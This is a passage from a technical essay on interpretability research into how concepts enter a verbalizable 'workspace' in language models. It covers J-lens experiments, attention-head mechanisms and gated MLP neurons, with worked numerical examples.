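| Character count | State the count | Moderately often | Yes |
| Character count | Give its first letter | Most often | Yes |
| Language | Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Language | Detect a change of language | Yes | Hardly |
| Language | Name the language | Yes | Yes |
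| Language | Name an author, greeting or currency | Yes | Yes |

A mechanism that explains why "Spanish" enters the workspace therefore doesn't yet explain why one task uses it and another doesn't.

This evidence is incomplete because the swap covered only the question's tokens. "Spanish" remained at the passage's positions, where attention heads could still read it when the model wrote its continuation. Extending the swap to the passage would show whether the continuation depends on the J-space.

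Another experiment shows that how a model uses a concept can vary with depth. The researchers wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the model reliably did both, then deleted the implied concept's J-lens vector in either the early or the late workspace layers.

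Deleting the "France" vector in the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both questions, as one would expect if those layers prepare the output. Deleting it in the early layers barely affected naming, but the model said "France" about five times as often when it should have avoided the word. Deleting another concept from the same category didn't have this effect. The model seems to need the early "France" vector to avoid saying "France", but not to say it. A reading from the early workspace layers can therefore show a concept that the model later reports without using that early representation.

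### Instructions about what to think

The researchers also told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on something unrelated, such as citrus fruits or evaluating 3² − 2. They read the J-lens at the copied words. In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers under the fruit instruction. Under the arithmetic instruction, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in deeper layers.

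The researchers then varied the instruction, using five to eight phrasings of each type of instruction. They counted a trial as positive if the target word ranked first at any layer and position.

The target appeared in the workspace in almost no trials when the prompt didn't name it, and in most trials when the prompt mentioned it without any instruction. Telling the model to concentrate on the target raised the rate only a little more, and telling it not to think about the target left the rate about the same as mentioning it alone. Only describing the target as irrelevant to the task lowered the rate well below that level on every model tested.

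Anthropic's summary for general readers correctly reports that a concept appears less when Claude is told not to think about it than when Claude is told to think about it, but the gap is small. The large drop came from calling the concept irrelevant. Both the paper and the summary compare the result to the "white bear" effect, in which people who try to suppress a thought have it more often. The concept did appear more when Claude was told not to think about it than when the prompt never named it, but no more than when the prompt merely mentioned it. These trials therefore show failed suppression but no rebound.

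These results are hard to explain by demand alone. The prompt mentioned a concept without asking the model to use it, yet the concept appeared in the J-space many words later, during an unrelated copying task. The measure doesn't show how long the concept stayed there, because appearing in one layer at one position was enough to count.

A request also doesn't guarantee that the right content enters the workspace. In a third version of the task, the model had to track line widths silently, and the researchers measured what share of the top-ranked numbers matched the true width. On Claude Opus 4.5, the share ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the prompt's phrasing. Some prompts asked the model to count the characters, while others asked it less directly to work out the column number. The researchers think this task is harder to perform and to specify than the other two.

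### Two named strategies, one in the workspace

Merely mentioning a concept is often enough to bring it into the J-space, but not always, as a repeat-or-switch choice shows. The prompt lists past choices between A and B, ending in A, and tells the model that the last outcome made it happy or sad. The model must consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter.

The prompt names both strategies, but only the fitting one is strongly present in the J-space at the final full stop. The J-space contains "repeat" and "continuation" in the "happy" version, and "switch" and "change" in the "sad" version. When the researchers replaced each version's strategy words with those of the other, the model answered B to the "happy" prompt and A to the "sad" prompt.

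The model has to work out what to do from the reported outcome, and the layer that computes "repeat" may write the result straight into the J-space. If so, no separate step lets "repeat" in and keeps "switch" out, even though the result looks like selection between two candidates. To find out whether such a step exists, one would have to check whether both strategies are present outside the J-space in the layers just before one of them appears in it.

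In this example, the researchers read the strategies only at the end of the prompt, whereas in the copying task a mentioned concept could appear at any copied word. "Switch" might have been in the J-space earlier in the "happy" prompt and dropped out, much as old words do when a list changes topic.

### Imagined and real properties

In most of these experiments, the information in the J-space is also true of the text. In an appendix study, the researchers separated the two by asking the model to imagine a property the text doesn't have. For example, they gave it a JavaScript snippet and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They compared this with the same snippet under a neutral instruction and with a matched snippet of real Python. They repeated these comparisons for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 texts for each.

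At the text's own tokens they took two measurements. One was the J-lens activation of words for the property, such as "python". The other used a linear probe, a single direction that separates texts with the property from texts without it. If $\mu_{+}$ is the average activation on real Python and $\mu_{-}$ the average on other code, the probe direction is

$$p = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Before using the probe, the researchers removed its J-space component, made from up to 25 J-lens vectors. The rest of the probe measures how strongly the activation resembles real Python in ways that don't involve the word "python".

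Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-space by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by no more than about one in any category. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, yet in some categories they left the name out of the J-space almost entirely. For example, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

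So a property's name can be in the J-space when the text lacks that property, and absent when the text has it. This is stronger evidence than the paired questions, because each category has 24 texts and the researchers measured the non-J-space representation directly instead of inferring it from the next word. It also counts against the idea that any feature enters once it is strong enough, because the tense feature was very strong and its name did not enter.

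The study doesn't rule out that instructions also change something outside the J-space. The probe detects how real Python differs from other code, and the model might represent "imagined Python" along another direction that the probe misses. This is likely, since the layers before the workspace presumably process the instruction before any of them writes "python".

### Information the model has but cannot retrieve

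Evidence from an open-weight model, obtained without the J-lens, points to a similar gap between having information and being able to report it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters in a text. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the model represents both Bob's trait and Alice's on Bob's tokens, but along different sets of directions, which they call the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot, respectively.

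Linear classifiers trained on activations from 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, could read both the current character's trait and the previous one's from a single token. The classifier weights for these two slots were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so a component that reads "tall" from one slot would largely fail to detect it in the other.

To find out what the model uses each slot for, the researchers replaced the activations on a character's tokens with activations from a prompt where the relevant name or trait was different. They ran 200 trials per task. When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or what the tall person was called, replacing the activations on Alice's tokens changed the answer. Replacing those on Bob's tokens had virtually no effect, even though a classifier could decode Alice's trait from them.

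The model still uses the prior-entity slot. When the question was who came after Alice, changing the tokens of the characters that followed shifted the answer. The effect was larger through the attention heads' keys than through their values, the vectors that heads copy. The natural interpretation is that Bob's tokens carry a marker meaning "comes after Alice", which a head uses to find those tokens and copy Bob's name from them. The model never reports the marker itself.

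In another task, the model had to say whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey added directions to the activations instead of replacing them, because a replacement would also have carried over the conflict. When they made the prior-entity slot on Bob's tokens represent "uncool", the model became more likely to report a conflict. This worked when they changed the input to the MLPs but not when they changed the keys and values, so the MLPs apparently combine the two traits and compute the conflict.

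Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues see a parallel with their own findings, since in both cases the model's ability to report information depends on the form in which it represents that information. But Bogdan and Lindsey didn't test whether the current-entity slot lies in the J-space. Their results also complicate the idea that material outside the workspace serves only automatic processing, because the model answers an explicit question, "Who came after Alice?", with the help of a representation it can't use for direct retrieval.

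Not all transformers have this limit. In sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word order pushes the model to store two facts on one token. Qwen3-32B answered questions about such sentences barely better than chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. Most models did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. The two stronger models may have a more capable prior-entity slot or a way around it, and Bogdan and Lindsey don't know which.

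### Does content enter when a later operation needs it?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model uses the J-space for flexible computations, where what it does with a result depends on the context, and not for automatic ones. Line wrapping always uses the character count in the same way, so a dedicated circuit can handle it. But answering a question might require the count, its first letter or its double, and with a common format the model doesn't need a separate circuit for each.

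The character-count results fit this rule very well, so a later need can bring content into the workspace, but content also enters without one. In the passage-language results, the rule explains when the model used the J-space, since only naming the language and reasoning from it depended on the J-space. It doesn't explain what entered, because "Spanish" was just as present when the model continued the text. The rule also fails for concepts that a prompt only mentioned. After post-training, a model's J-space can even contain "unsafe" while it reads a user's message, before anyone has asked about safety.

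The converse is doubtful too, since some content stays out of the workspace even though a context-specified operation needs it. The researchers traced how Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Replacing the next result, 42, with 63 favoured 70 (63 + 7). Later steps clearly take these results from the J-space. But replacing the J-lens vectors of 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, although the prompt specifies what to do with them just as clearly. The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. A defender of the rule could say that adding two small numbers is automatic, so only the sum has to enter. That may be right, but the rule then needs a way to recognise automatic computations without looking at the J-space.

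In a broader test, the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position through a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next, and measured performance on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest deletion barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammaticality, finding the odd one out, or extracting answers from a passage. Performance on two-step reasoning, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, and trivia questions fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

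The rule predicts some of these results, but others would have been hard to guess. Language models have practised translation extensively, and many trivia questions need only a single fact. Finding the odd one out seems to call for a flexible comparison, yet it survived. The researchers propose that the surviving tasks need only shallow classification, comparison or recall, while the impaired ones need recall or free writing based on something the model has inferred. This explanation fits the results reasonably well, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them.

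The test on mathematics problems supports the rule better. The deletion hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Written steps can replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space, as we would expect if the J-space mainly serves to hold such results.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know how general the rule is, and that they chose their main tasks because the difference between flexible and automatic computation was clear in them. They also suggest that one could define a computation as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. That definition is usable, but it would make the rule true by definition, so the rule couldn't be used to predict anything.

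A weaker version may fit better, in which content enters either because the prompt calls for it or because that kind of content is often useful for many different operations. The language of a passage bears on almost anything a user might ask about it, while the length of a line rarely matters except for deciding where to break it. This would explain why "Spanish" enters by default and "46" doesn't. This is only a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring how often each kind of information is useful from training text, not from J-lens readings.

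It is also uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond Claude. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but a model could have a working memory that the J-lens can read even if the task had much less influence on what enters it than it does in Claude.

### Constraints on any mechanism

Some of these constraints rest on single examples and others on dozens of trials, but a proposed mechanism should account for all of them.

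1. **Distant requests matter.** A question or instruction can change what enters at later tokens that are themselves identical, so attention must carry some signal from the request.
2. **Strength is not enough.** A feature can be strong, and can guide the next word, while its name stays out of the J-space.
3. **The text need not have the property.** An instruction can put "python" into the J-space at the tokens of a JavaScript program, so the mechanism can't only copy properties it detects in the text.
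4. **Some content enters without a request.** The language of a passage and concepts that the prompt merely mentions can enter when the task has no use for them.
5. **Control is uneven.** Calling a concept irrelevant keeps it out much better than forbidding the model to think about it.
6. **Results can enter as well as inputs.** The J-space can contain a conclusion such as "repeat", or a sum whose operands the model handles elsewhere.
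7. **Entry does not settle use.** The same word can control the answer in one task and have little or no effect in another, so something after entry must determine which computations read it.

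## Selection by attention heads

In the paired-question experiment, the passage's tokens are identical in both runs, so the question can affect how the model processes them only through attention heads. A head may copy information from the question's tokens, or it may only give those tokens more weight in one run than in the other, which leaves less weight for the passage in that run, so the head copies less from it.

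Attention heads could contribute to selection in several ways. They could carry the task signal by writing something like "the user wants the part of speech" at the passage's tokens. They could fetch content by reading a feature from outside the workspace and writing it along a J-lens vector. They could also relay content already in the J-space to other positions. Only fetching brings content into the workspace for the first time. If heads only carry the task signal, an MLP has to write the content, and relaying only copies content that some component has already written there.

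Some J-lens readings suggest that the task signal arrives before the results. When the model silently evaluated 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found "arithmetic" and "math" at the copied words in earlier layers than "nine" and "seven". When it silently counted the characters in each line, "lines" and "length" appeared before "forty". The copied words have nothing to do with arithmetic, so heads must have brought the description of the task there. The readings don't show whether heads also brought the results or whether MLPs computed them at those positions.

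### One weight per position

A head can choose which token to read from much more easily than it can choose which of that token's features to copy. Suppose the residual stream at position $s$ contains two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. A head at position $t$ then copies this from $s$:

$$A_{ts}\,W_{OV}(a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2) = A_{ts}\,\big(a_1 W_{OV} f_1 + a_2 W_{OV} f_2\big)$$

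The attention weight $A_{ts}$ is a single number that multiplies both features. Every feature at $s$ can influence this weight through the key, but the head cannot give one feature at $s$ a larger attention weight than another.

Suppose a head attends to two positions with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.50. If a question raises one position's score by 3, that position's weight becomes $e^3/(e^3+1) \approx 0.95$. Suppose also that this position holds the feature for past tense at strength 2 and the feature for British spelling at strength 1, and that the head copies them onto the J-lens vectors for "past" and "British". The higher weight raises the strength at which the head writes "past" from 1.00 to 1.91 and "British" from 0.50 to 0.95, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. So however much a question about spelling changes the scores, it can't make this head write "British" more strongly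 relative to "past".

The head's OV circuit could select which feature is copied, but the selection would be the same in every context because $W_{OV}$ is fixed after training. If $W_{OV}$ maps the spelling feature to zero, the head copies only the tense, even when the user asks about spelling.

Two heads with different OV circuits can together select a feature based on the question. Suppose a tense head copies only the tense feature, onto "past", and a spelling head copies only the spelling feature, onto "British". Each head divides its attention between the passage token and one other token. The passage token's attention score is 3 higher than the other token's when the question is about the head's property, and 3 lower otherwise.

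| Question | Weight in the tense head | Weight in the spelling head | Strength of "past" | Strength of "British" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this happen? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.05 |
| Which spelling is this? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| What is the next word? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The features at the passage token are the same in all three rows. The table reproduces the pattern of the paired-question experiment, including the near absence of both labels when the model only has to predict the next word. It also shows that the task signal must reach the position where the heads form their queries, and that each property a question can select needs its own head, or at least its own combination of heads. The heads can form their queries at the passage token itself, because a head can attend to its own position.

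It is unclear whether real models have enough suitable heads. One open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has 1,152 heads, and each can pass on at most 128 independent directions out of the 4,096 in the residual stream. Each head therefore discards most of what it reads, which this mechanism requires, but a user might ask about far more than 1,152 properties. Combinations of heads could cover more properties.

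Heads would also need to write in different directions, since otherwise switching from one to another would change little. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on this by dividing the size of the heads' combined contribution by the sum of their separate sizes. This ratio would be 0.5 for four equally strong contributions at right angles to each other, and 1 for four identical ones. It was close to the value for right angles in the small open model Pythia-410M during training, and typically at all depths in several finished models. This makes a choice between heads possible, but it doesn't show that models use such a choice to decide what enters the workspace.

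A later non-linear step could also separate the features. Suppose an MLP neuron responds to each label only above a strength of 1.5. Raising the single head's weight from 0.50 to 0.95 would then let "past" through at 1.91 and still block "British" at 0.95. But a threshold always favours the stronger feature, and in the imagination experiment a very strong tense feature stayed unnamed while an instruction alone put other labels into the J-space. The neuron would also need the task signal as an input, which would make it a gate. Some models also multiply each head's output by its own gate, a mechanism that belongs under gating.

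### How a head does nothing

In the last row of the table, both heads are effectively off. Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so the head can't turn off by lowering all of them. Lowering every score by 3 leaves the weights unchanged. To stop copying from the passage, the head has to attend to something outside it.

In trained models, many heads often give most of their weight to the first token of the text, although it holds nothing relevant. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. This lets a head add almost nothing to its output when its OV circuit turns the sink's residual stream into a very small vector. For example, if a head gives 0.95 of its weight to a sink whose copied vector has length 0.1, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.095 to the output.

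A sink lets a head act as a gate, contributing more in some contexts than in others. The limit on selection still applies, because moving attention to the sink weakens everything the head copies from the passage by the same factor. Sinks can also make attention maps misleading. A head that looks permanently fixed on the first token may copy only in response to certain questions, and researchers would have to try those questions to find out.

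### Heads that select tokens by task

Attention heads can select precisely when the candidates are on different tokens. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit behind this in 2022 and found that some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others write a signal at the final position that changes the queries of later heads, which then read mostly from "Mary" instead of "John" and copy that name. The signal only has to change where the later heads read, so it doesn't need to contain the answer.

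More recent work has found heads that apply a criterion from the prompt to a whole list. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model Llama-70B a list of items followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. A small set of heads in the middle layers attended mostly to the fruit. The researchers then inserted these heads' queries into a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The heads attended to the fruit in the new list, and in 86% of trials the model ranked it above every other item.

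The query therefore holds the criterion in a form that works on other lists. Heads the researchers found using object categories worked nearly as well for people's professions (84%), less well for nationalities (50%) and landmarks' countries (58%), and hardly at all for words that rhyme (4%), so they select by meaning rather than sound. If Claude has similar heads, this is a reason to expect them to help more with questions about topics than with questions about spelling or line length, although both kinds of property can enter Claude's J-space on request.

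Transferring the queries had little effect when the request came before the list. In that case, the model relies more on another strategy, in which it checks each item while reading it and stores a flag on the item's tokens that marks whether the item matches. The model can't do this when the request comes at the end, because it processes the items before it reaches the criterion.

In Claude's paired-question experiment, the question comes before the passage. If Claude works like Llama-70B here, the selection happens at the passage's tokens as the model reads them. Attention heads would bring the criterion there, and a component at each token would work out whether the criterion is met. This fits heads carrying a task signal better than heads fetching content. The comparison is loose, since Sen Sharma and colleagues studied list items and did not look for a workspace, but it suggests a simple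 variation in which the question comes after the passage. The label could then no longer appear at the passage's tokens in response to the question, and heads at the question's tokens would have to find the property.

Researchers have also isolated task signals as single directions, called function vectors or task vectors. They extract such a vector from the model's activations on a prompt that gives a few examples of a task, such as naming a word's opposite. When they add the vector to the activations on a prompt without examples, the model can often still perform the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that earlier studies could interpret these vectors as vocabulary words, and that a few heads transport them at depths similar to those of the heads that relay J-space content.

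A task signal may therefore be part of the workspace's content, as the appearance of "arithmetic" and "math" at the copied words also suggests. If so, the signal would help determine what enters the workspace next, and the explanation would also have to cover how the signal itself got there.

The model's weights suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly J-lens vectors pass through each head's query, key, value and output weights, and how much this varies between heads. A high variance means that particular heads are specialized for handling those vectors. J-lens vectors scored far above random directions for the value and output weights, which control what a head copies. They also scored above random directions for the query and key weights, which control where a head reads, but by less. Heads thus mainly copy workspace content rather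 than using it to determine where they read. Much of the information that does determine this probably lies along other directions, which the J-lens would not show.

### Pointing and fetching in vision-language models

The clearest separation of these roles comes from models that take images as well as text. In such a model, each region of an image has its own tokens, so a head can pick out a region's content just by choosing where to read. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads that do this in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model 500 comic strips with six panels each, asked about each panel in turn, and recorded how much attention every head gave to the panel in question:

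$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Here $A_{k,k}$ is the total weight that the final token gives to panel $k$ when the prompt asks about panel $k$. The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, are mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model describes a strip freely, these heads stay on the panel being described and shift to the next within a few tokens of the description doing so.

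To test whether these gaze heads control the description, the researchers forced them to read from one chosen panel and left the rest of the model unchanged. When asked for the main event in the strip, the model described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The same change to random heads did not redirect the answer, and applying it to all heads made the output nonsensical. In one example, the researchers switched the chosen panel every 50 tokens. The model kept numbering its panels in order but described whichever panel the gaze heads were reading from. The heads seem to determine the visual content of the description but not the structure of the text around it.

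The intervention sets the heads' attention by hand, so it shows what happens once a panel is chosen, not how the model chooses it. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues traced that choice in the same model in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). Their images are strips of panels that each contain a shape and a letter, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" They ran the model on two images with different questions and copied single components from one run into the other. They designed each pair so that the letter the model answered with revealed what the copied component contained.

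At the word "star", a group of attention heads called binding heads matches the request to the image. When the queries of eight heads were replaced with those from a run where the request was about a heart, the model gave the letter in its own image's heart in 81.0% of cases. When eight heads read another image's keys instead, the model looked for the star where that image had it in 83.1% of cases. The queries therefore hold the request, and the keys hold the layout. The values that the heads copy to the word "star" seem to hold only the location of a panel, not the letter inside it, because replacing them with the other image's values left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases.

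Another group, the relay heads, carries this pointer to the colon before the model's answer. When the researchers blocked 16 of them from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. Gaze heads at the colon then use the pointer to retrieve the panel's content in a form that doesn't depend on the language of the question. Other heads and the last MLPs turn this content into a word in that language.

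The task signal acts through the queries of the binding heads, the relay heads carry the result of the match, and the gaze heads fetch the content. Together, these steps almost fully explain how the model selects which of several available pieces of content to report. The researchers found binding, relay and gaze heads at every size they tested, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. However, Gandikota and Bau found no comparable set of gaze heads in some model families that keep the image encoder frozen in training.

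Neither study measured the J-space, so neither shows at which step the letter would enter it. The pointer is a location in an image and has no obvious name, so the J-lens might miss it even if it is part of the workspace. The gaze heads are better candidates for an entry mechanism, because they deliver a concept that later components put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues speculate that gaze heads may play a similar role to the heads that relay J-space content in Claude.

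The result also depends on the six panels having separate tokens. A single token can carry a passage's tense, spelling and tone, and a head that attends to that token copies every feature its OV circuit passes. The visual mechanism would have to be combined with a choice between heads or a gate to select one of these properties.

In the experiments on lists of answers, the model's depth limits how it can track its progress. Later tokens can use what a token computes at one layer only from the next layer up. If each answer updated a running record and passed it to the next, the record would move up at least one layer each time and soon run out of layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model avoids this by recomputing its progress from the answers it has already written. The comma after an answer holds a cursor, which marks the place in the image up to which the list is complete. When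 they copied the state at the comma into a run that had not yet answered anything, in up to 91% of pairs the model skipped a panel that the other run had already dealt with.

The same constraint applies to content that seems to stay in the workspace as the text goes on. In Claude's workspace layers, the top J-lens word at one position tends to be the top word at nearby positions too. One head may have copied it to all of them from a single source, or each position may have selected it again. The J-lens readings look the same in both cases, but the constraint rules out a long chain of copies from token to token.

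### Broadcast heads

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues searched Claude's weights for heads that relay J-space content. They scored each head's OV circuit on two measures. Gain is how strongly the head copies J-lens vectors compared with random directions:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert W_{OV}\,v\rVert \text{ over J-lens vectors } v}{\text{mean of } \lVert W_{OV}\,u\rVert \text{ over random directions } u}$$

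Label preservation measures whether a vector still stands for the same word after the head copies it. If the copy of "spider" is more similar to the original "spider" vector than to any other word's vector, the head scores 1 for that word. If two other words' vectors are more similar, it scores 1/3. The researchers average these scores over the vocabulary and compare the result with the average for random directions, so a head that copies everything faithfully gets no credit.

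The researchers ranked the heads in the workspace layers on both measures, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1% broadcast heads. To check whether any large set of vectors would produce such heads, they repeated the search with other sets. One set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them. The best heads for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones. Most broadcast heads are in the first half of the workspace layers. The J-lens vectors vary along fewer dimensions there, so a single head can carry a larger share of them.

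The researchers then set the output of these heads to zero at every position, and did the same to random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Without broadcast heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens words that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an injected thought (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | No loss |

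Removing the broadcast heads leaves about 17 of 25 words, compared with 21 to 22 when the random heads are removed. Next-token prediction hardly changes, which fits the finding that most routine prediction doesn't depend on the J-space. The largest effect is on reports of injected thoughts.

That experiment is strong evidence that broadcast heads relay content, but it barely tests whether they select content for entry. The researchers wrote the J-lens vector into the user's message themselves, so the concept was in the workspace from the start. The model could name the concept in its answer only if heads carried it there from the message, and this mostly failed without the broadcast heads.

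The method of finding these heads also favours relay. Label preservation rewards a head for turning the "spider" vector into the "spider" vector. A head that fetched content would turn some other direction into the "spider" vector, and it could do this perfectly and still score badly:

$$\text{relay: } W_{OV}\,v_w \approx c\,v_w \qquad\qquad \text{fetching: } W_{OV}\,f_w \approx c\,v_w$$

Here $f_w$ is a feature outside the J-space that represents the same concept as the word $w$, and $c$ is a positive number. To find fetching heads, researchers would first need pairs of $f_w$ and $v_w$. For the character count, they might use the line-length features described earlier and the J-lens vectors for number words. Some broadcast heads could also fetch, because one OV circuit can map several directions onto the same output.

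The drop in J-lens words from 0.86 to 0.67 is harder to interpret. The lost words may have been copies of words at earlier positions, but they may also have depended on a task signal that the heads relayed. For example, if broadcast heads carry "arithmetic" to a copied word and an MLP there needs it to compute "nine", then removing those heads would keep "nine" out of the J-space even though no head had copied it. Checking whether each lost word was already in the J-space at an earlier position and lower layer would separate these cases.

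The two-thirds of the words that remain could have come from MLPs at the same position, from heads outside the top 1%, or from other heads taking over. Sen Sharma and colleagues saw such compensation with their filter heads, where changing one head often had little effect on the answer because others made up for it. The figure of 0.67 therefore does not measure how much workspace content depends on attention as a whole.

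Relay may explain why mentioning a concept is often enough to bring it into the J-space many words later. If a named concept is already in the J-space at its own tokens, broadcast heads can copy it to later positions without any component selecting it for the task. In the instruction "do not think about X", the prohibition comes before the concept, so the tokens of X could carry a mark that keeps later heads from copying them. In "X is irrelevant to this task", the tokens of X come before the word "irrelevant" and cannot reflect it, yet this kind of phrasing suppressed the concept much better. So the suppression must act through later tokens, perhaps by changing the queries at the copied words or by cancelling the concept after it arrives. The researchers used several phrasings of each instruction, so they could easily check this by comparing the phrasings by word order.

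Relay cannot explain the character count, because until the user asks for it, the J-space contains almost no number words for a broadcast head to copy. Heads may then spread the number words to many positions, but some component must turn the count into a number word in at least one position.

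## Selection by gating

An MLP could write the first number word into the J-space, because the character count and the user's request can both be in the residual stream it reads. In most current models, the MLP also multiplies two readings of that stream. *Prox* (2026), a paper on running MLPs more efficiently, describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted form of gated MLP and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

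### Joining content to task

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the formula for what one SwiGLU neuron adds to the residual stream $x$, once the model has rescaled it:

$$\phi(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\phi$ is SiLU, the function given in the first section. In that section's hypothetical neuron, $w_{\text{in}}$ responds to the count, $w_{\text{gate}}$ responds to a request for a count, and $w_{\text{out}}$ points along the J-lens vector for "46". Suppose the count signal is 4 whatever the user asks.

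| Gate input | SiLU of the gate input | Count signal | Amount written along "46" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (the user wants the next line) | −0.24 | 4 | −0.95 |
| 0 (no signal either way) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 (the user wants a count) | 2.86 | 4 | 11.4 |

The count is equally strong in all three rows, but it enters the J-space only in the last row. A closed gate still lets through up to 0.28 times the count signal with the sign reversed, which pushes "46" down slightly.

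An MLP without gates can do something similar with a threshold. If a neuron adds the two signals and subtracts 5, it outputs $\phi(4+3-5)\approx 1.76$ when the user wants a count and $\phi(4-2-5)\approx -0.14$ when the user doesn't. But a strong enough content signal can exceed the threshold without a request. With a content signal of 9 and no request, this neuron outputs $\phi(9-2-5)\approx 1.76$, while the gated neuron outputs −2.1. A past-tense sentence can raise the tense feature by six standard deviations without bringing "past" near the top of the J-lens ranking. Multiplication explains this more easily than a threshold does, although a very high threshold could also explain it.

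A gate of this kind depends on earlier components for part of the selection. Number words entered the J-space both when the user asked for the count and when the user asked for its first letter. The gate therefore has to respond to something like "the count is needed", a signal that an earlier component has to compute from either question. Attention heads in a lower layer than the neuron then have to bring that signal to the neuron's position.

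The gate also needs content to act on. When Claude reads JavaScript while instructed to imagine Python, the concept "python" can't come from the code. Attention heads would have to copy it from the instruction, and a gate could then control only how strongly the model writes it.

### MLP gain

The most direct measurement of how Claude's MLPs treat the workspace comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues took a direction $v$ of length 1, applied the next layer's MLP to it, and compared the length of the output with the median for random directions $u$:

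$$\text{MLP gain}(v)=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median of }\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

The gain for J-lens vectors was near 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them and fell again in the last layers. The gain for the comparison set, the directions in which single neurons of the preceding layer write, stayed near 1 throughout. Among sparse-autoencoder features, those most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, while the gain for the less aligned half stayed near 1.

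This shows that MLPs respond much more strongly to workspace directions than to most others, but not how a concept comes to lie along one of those directions. The gain of the "46" vector is the same whether or not the user wants a count, and it gives no information about a count that the model has so far represented only in other directions. The measure also ignores the direction of the output, so an MLP that turned "spider" into "legs" would score as highly as one that made "spider" stronger.

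The test could even miss a perfect content-and-task gate. If the neuron in the table receives only the count direction, its gate input is 0, so its output is 0. The request direction alone also gives 0, because there is no count to multiply. The neuron produces a large output only when both directions are present, but the test applies one at a time. The researchers acknowledge that the real gain may depend on what else is in the activation. Repeating the measurement with a request added to the input would show how much the gain changes.

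High gain could still matter after a gate opens, because even a number word that the gate writes weakly would have a large effect on the next layer.

### Gates that are open by default

"Spanish" enters the J-space when the model reads a Spanish passage, even if the task doesn't require it. A gate that opens only when the task requires the feature can't explain this, but the same kind of neuron can if its gate is normally open. Suppose a feature that is active at nearly every token holds the gate input at 3, and an inhibitory feature subtracts 5 when active. A content signal of 4 then normally produces an output of 11.4, which the inhibitory feature reduces to −0.95.

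An inhibitory gate uses the same numbers as the request gate but has the opposite default. It lets content in when no signal about the task reaches the neuron, whereas a request gate keeps it out. Inhibitory gates therefore suit concepts that a prompt merely mentions, which often appear in the J-space at later tokens. With such a gate, calling a concept irrelevant could keep it out, if that phrasing activates an inhibitory feature and "don't think about it" mostly does not.

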